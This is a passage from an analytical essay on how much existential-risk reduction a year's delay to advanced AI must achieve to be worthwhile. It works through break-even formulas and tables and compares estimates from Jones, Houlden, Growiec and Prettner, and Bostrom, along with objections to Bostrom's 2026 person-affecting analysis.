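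If AI eventually supported ten times as many people, all at a utility of 7, a year's delay would lose the equivalent of nearly 11 years of life at today's standard per person alive now. A person-affecting view of ethics would exclude almost all of this loss, as it would with Bostrom's much larger estimate of lost lives.

Higher incomes also don't automatically lead to larger populations, as low birth rates in rich countries show. For the next few decades, a delay to AI would probably affect population mainly through deaths that better medicine could have prevented. It would prevent large numbers of additional lives from ever beginning only if AI later led to digital minds, settlements in space or a lasting rise in birth rates.

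## How much catastrophe risk a year's delay must remove

A year's delay loses some welfare, but it may give people time to make AI safer. The *break-even risk reduction* is the fall in the probability of existential catastrophe that exactly offsets the lost welfare. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than this.

### A formula for short delays

Suppose yearly welfare is $u_0$ until AI arrives, then jumps to $u_1$ and stays there. Launching AI carries a one-time probability *p* of a catastrophe that ends all welfare. Future welfare loses weight at an *effective discount rate* of ρ (rho) a year, which combines impatience with the effects of births and deaths.

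A constant stream of $u_1$ a year is worth $u_1/\rho$ in total, so launching now is worth

$$(1-p)\,\frac{u_1}{\rho}.$$

If people instead wait *D* years and lower the risk by Δ, they get *D* years at $u_0$ followed by a safer launch, which counts for slightly less because it comes later:

$$D\,u_0+(1-\rho D)(1-p+\Delta)\,\frac{u_1}{\rho}.$$

Setting the two equal, and ignoring the tiny product of Δ and ρ*D*, gives the break-even risk reduction:

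$$\Delta\approx\rho D\left[(1-p)-\frac{u_0}{u_1}\right].$$

This formula is a simplification for the comparisons below, not a published result. It leaves out that welfare would rise gradually and that AI might also lower death rates.

With γ at 2, welfare is 6 today and 7 with unlimited consumption, so a one-year delay loses a seventh of the value of a year of abundance. At a discount rate of 2%, the whole future is worth 50 years of abundance. The delay therefore loses 1/350 of the future's value and must remove about 0.29 percentage points of catastrophe risk to be worthwhile. With logarithmic utility and a 50-fold rise in consumption, it must remove about 0.79 points.

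Both figures apply when the risk of launching now is close to zero. If the risk is higher, people lose less by waiting, because they might not survive to enjoy the benefits they postpone. With a risk of 10% and a γ of 2, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay is less than 0.09 points.

If the risk of catastrophe is above about 14%, waiting is better even if it doesn't make AI any safer. At 14%, launching gives an 86% chance of a welfare of 7, which is worth no more than the 6 that people already have. At any higher risk, launching lowers expected welfare, so it is better to do it later or never. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is 39%.

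For longer delays, $e^{\rho D}-1$ should replace ρ*D*. A ten-year delay would have to remove 3.2 percentage points of catastrophe risk if γ is 2, or 8.7 points with logarithmic utility.

### Patience and longer lives

More patient people give more weight to the future that a catastrophe would destroy, so they should accept a year's delay for a smaller reduction in risk. If AI changes only consumption, halving the discount rate halves the reduction needed to break even.

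Lower mortality instead raises the break-even reduction. Suppose AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. The effective discount rate then falls from 2% to 1.5% after the launch, because more people survive to each later year. The ratio of the total value of the future without AI to its value with AI replaces $u_0/u_1$ in the formula. With γ at 2, the future is worth 6/0.02 = 300 without AI and 7/0.015 = 467 with it. The ratio is therefore 0.64, and the break-even reduction rises to 0.71 percentage points.

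| Effective discount rate before AI | γ = 2 | Logarithmic utility, 50 times the consumption | γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.57 points | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 0.55% | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

In the last column, the break-even reduction never falls below half a percentage point, however patient people are. A year's delay means an extra 0.5% of the population dies, so the chance of everyone dying has to fall by about the same amount to compensate. This assumes a constant birth *rate*, which makes every later generation 0.5% smaller too. If the *number* of births stayed constant instead, the population would recover, and the break-even reduction would shrink towards zero as people became more patient.

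### Comparing AI with no AI

The best-known thresholds come from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, which calculates the largest one-time extinction risk society should accept to have AI at all. In its main example, AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, and the effective discount rate is 2%. The thresholds are then about 35% when γ is 1.01 (nearly log utility), 4.9% when γ is 2, and 1.9% when γ is 3. If AI also halves the death rate, they rise to 57%, 29% and 27%.

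These cutoffs compare launching AI now with never launching it, though people sometimes read them as the loss from slowing down. The table adds the reduction in catastrophe risk at which a one-year delay breaks even, calculated under his assumptions for a launch with very little risk.

| γ | Cutoff against never having AI | One-year delay must remove | Cutoff if AI halves the death rate | One-year delay must then remove |
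|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 0.7 points | 57% | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.2 | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.1 | 27% | 0.6 |

The delay figures are 17 to 52 times smaller than the cutoffs because a delay gives up one year of AI's benefits, while abstaining gives up all of them. With γ at 2, the figure is 0.2 points instead of 0.29 because consumption takes time to grow.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, in a case where AI brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate, his cutoff for γ = 2 rises from 30% to 91%, while the break-even reduction for a year's delay falls from 0.71 points to 0.51. A lower discount rate makes longer lives more valuable, which is a strong reason to have AI eventually, but it also makes the future more valuable to protect in the meantime.

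Jones says that his analysis leaves out safety work. He writes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be lowered any further, and that calculations like his apply after that. His cutoffs are therefore more useful for deciding whether to launch AI once safety work no longer lowers the risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also compare futures with and without advanced AI. They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth after an AI takeover, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all, unless utility can grow without limit.

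They expect growth to rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. But if utility has an upper limit, faster growth justifies little extra risk. In Jones's model with γ at 2, increasing AI-driven growth from 10% to 30% raises the highest acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 6.3%.

Growiec and Prettner's estimate of willingness to pay for safety doesn't measure how much a delay would lose, although waiting is one way to trade output for safety. They note that the total risk from AI should be higher than the risk they consider, because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse.

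### Models that include a pause

In a simpler model, Jones lets society choose how long to run AI. Growth is 10% a year while AI runs, but each year also carries a risk of extinction. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction.

With a yearly risk of 1%, that limit is 10, above the 6 that a year of life is worth today. Under logarithmic utility, people should run AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start, because the limit is 5, which is already below 6.

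Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) makes this model more realistic by letting the economy grow 2% a year without AI. That change alone cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15 when γ is 1.01. The paper then adds a six-month pause before AI starts. In its example, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which the pause lowers to 0.95% or 0.9%.

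He finds that the pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In all his other cases, the pause lowers welfare by up to about 0.4%.

The losses at high γ are hard to reproduce. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2%, running AI for the best length of time, about two and a half years, adds only 1.2% to the value of the future, so delaying that gain by six months loses very little. A calculation that follows his description gives a net gain of about 0.07% from the pause, even with the smaller reduction in risk. His negative results may depend on other parameter values, or one of the calculations may contain a mistake.

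Houlden also looked for the best length of pause. In August 2025 he announced that his code for this part had stopped at local optima instead of the best overall answer, and that with corrected code he finds worthwhile pauses he had originally missed. The correction doesn't apply to the six-month results. He warns against taking any of these numbers too literally and says a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety work.

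Damon Binder's timing rule considers only survival, not consumption. As Bostrom (2026) summarises it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. When AI risk is 5%, another year raises the chance of a safe launch by about half a percentage point, so waiting is worthwhile. When AI risk has fallen to 1%, another year adds only 0.1 points, so it is time to launch.

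The answer depends heavily on the risk people face each year while they wait. If that risk were 0.035%, as Ord's estimates imply, people should wait until AI risk had fallen to about 0.35%.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, is at the patient extreme. He argued that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

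If a settled future lasts at least a billion years and every year counts equally, one percent of it is at least 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay gains at least as much as it loses if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. That is about three million times smaller than the 0.29 points in the first example.

Nearly all of this difference comes from the discount rate. At 2% a year, the entire future is worth only 50 years of abundance, so losing a seventh of a year matters, while the same loss is negligible over a billion years.

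Besides patience, the result requires rejecting the person-affecting view and assuming that survival leads to a very long and good future. If humanity would probably die out from some other cause within 10,000 years, reducing catastrophe risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about a century.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches a very different answer because it takes the person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway, most of them within a few decades.

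He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately instead of never would then increase life expectancy if

$$(1-p)\times1400>40,$$

which holds for any risk of universal death below 97%.

Like Jones's cutoffs, that 97% isn't the amount of risk a delay must remove. The break-even formula gives that amount when the yearly death rate, 1/40, replaces the discount rate and the ratio of life expectancies, 40/1400, replaces $u_0/u_1$. If the initial risk is close to zero, a one-year delay has to remove about 2.4 percentage points of risk, because one in 40 people dies before the launch and misses a much longer life. This is eight times the 0.29 points in the first example and 24 million times the figure from *Astronomical Waste*.

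The amount of risk a year's delay must remove depends on how much longer superintelligence would let people live. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to the 40 people have left. Launching it beats never launching only if the risk of catastrophe is below 33%, a lower cutoff than with longer lives, and a year's delay needs to remove only about 0.8 percentage points of that risk.

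The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay also varies with age. It is about 10 percentage points for someone with ten years left to live, but only 1.6 points for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the optimal delay.

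*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, some of which are shown in the next table. In the first four columns of results, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The second column adds a 3% discount rate, the third also makes life twice as good after AI, and the fourth also gives each extra year less value in a longer life. The last column keeps all of these assumptions but changes how fast safety improves.

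| Initial risk | Life-years only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good | Extra years count for less | Fast safety progress at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 6.3 years |

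In the last column, AI capable of becoming superintelligent already exists, so researchers can test the real system. Bostrom assumes that safety work then removes 70% of the remaining risk a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A risk of 20% falls to about 10.5% in the first 16 months or so. Another year would remove only about half a percentage point, too little to justify waiting longer.

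He therefore recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up the earlier work to reach the productive stage sooner.

When the initial risk is 20% or more, Bostrom's paper often supports a pause at least as long as the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. They differ more about timing, since Amodei wants the extra time before models reach critical levels of capability and Bostrom thinks it would be most useful afterwards.

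In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know the initial risk but can run safety tests. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing it. In one scenario, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing makes the launch two years earlier and raises the risk slightly, because the developer can launch sooner if the system keeps passing. A developer who can learn about the risk along the way does better by using that evidence to decide when to launch than by fixing a date in advance.

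### Objections to Bostrom's 2026 paper

The most important objection is that these models give no weight to future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this, but even a small weight could change the answer completely. Suppose half of our concern goes to existing people, for whom the break-even reduction in risk is 2.4 points, and half goes to the long-term future, for which almost any reduction is enough. The answer then depends far more on how we combine the two than on any of his assumptions about medicine.

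A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls the life-year calculation technically correct but says it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The commenter expects people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom appears to have replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thinks it could form part of a more plausible view.

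In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström is harsher, describing Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65, so not everyone whose interests Bostrom counts wants to hurry. "Accelerationism" fits the paper's advice to develop the capability quickly, but not the pause that follows.

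The models also treat a 20% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of one person in five. Bostrom notes that *p* can stand for the expected share of the population that dies, and Jones makes the same assumption. Most people would surely consider extinction worse, since no one would be left to carry anything on. Jones acknowledges that treating it as worse could lead to more conservative cutoffs.

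The large loss from waiting also depends on people continuing to die at today's rate until superintelligence arrives. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI slowed ageing first, waiting would do much less harm. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks a 50-year wait might make sense. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is, although his results depend on it.

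Bostrom's other caveats mostly count against pauses. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. A pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. He prefers that a leading developer use some of its lead to work on safety, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, so a year-long pause would need cooperation. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

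I think these objections leave the calculations mostly intact but greatly limit their use. The calculations show what a person who cares only about living longer should want, given the assumed medical gains. A government also has to consider people who aren't born yet.

 

### How much risk a year of safety work could remove

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the rates in these models are assumptions. Bostrom uses rates from zero to 99% a year to cover the possibilities, and Houlden assumes that a six-month pause removes 5% or 10% of the yearly risk.

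It may be easier to ask what share of catastrophes an extra year would prevent. If the risk is 10% and one catastrophe in 20 would come from a flaw that researchers could find and fix with another year, the delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point. The table shows the share of catastrophes a year's delay would have to prevent to break even. The first two columns of results use a 2% discount rate.

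| Risk of launching now | γ = 2, consumption only | γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate | Existing people only, 1,400-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 69% | More than all of them |
| 5% | 3.7% | 12% | 46% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 5% | 22% |
| 20% | None | 1.6% | 10% |

At a 1% risk of catastrophe, a year's delay can remove so little risk that it is hard to justify on any of these assumptions, unless people give much more weight to the distant future. At 10%, preventing one catastrophe in 20 seems achievable if researchers spend the year on safety and developers act on what they find. Preventing more than one in five, as the last column requires, is much harder.

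McAleese guessed that a year of research removes one percentage point from a risk of 50%. That would be more than enough to justify a year's delay in the first two columns of results, where waiting is worthwhile at that risk even without safety progress. It would be slightly too little for existing people with 1,400-year lives, for whom the delay would have to remove about 1.2 points.

Any risk a delay adds must be subtracted from the risk it removes. On Ord's estimates, other dangers during the wait would add a few hundredths of a percentage point. Losing a lead could add much more. If the delay had a one-in-ten chance of putting another developer ahead, and that developer's AI was ten percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, the delay would add one percentage point of risk. That is more than the break-even reduction in most of the examples with a 2% discount rate, so a badly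 designed delay could easily do more harm than good.

The best length of delay also varies widely under these assumptions. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The best delay is then about 14 years if AI improves only consumption, and about five years if it also halves the death rate. If only existing people count and they could live for 1,400 years, the best delay is zero.
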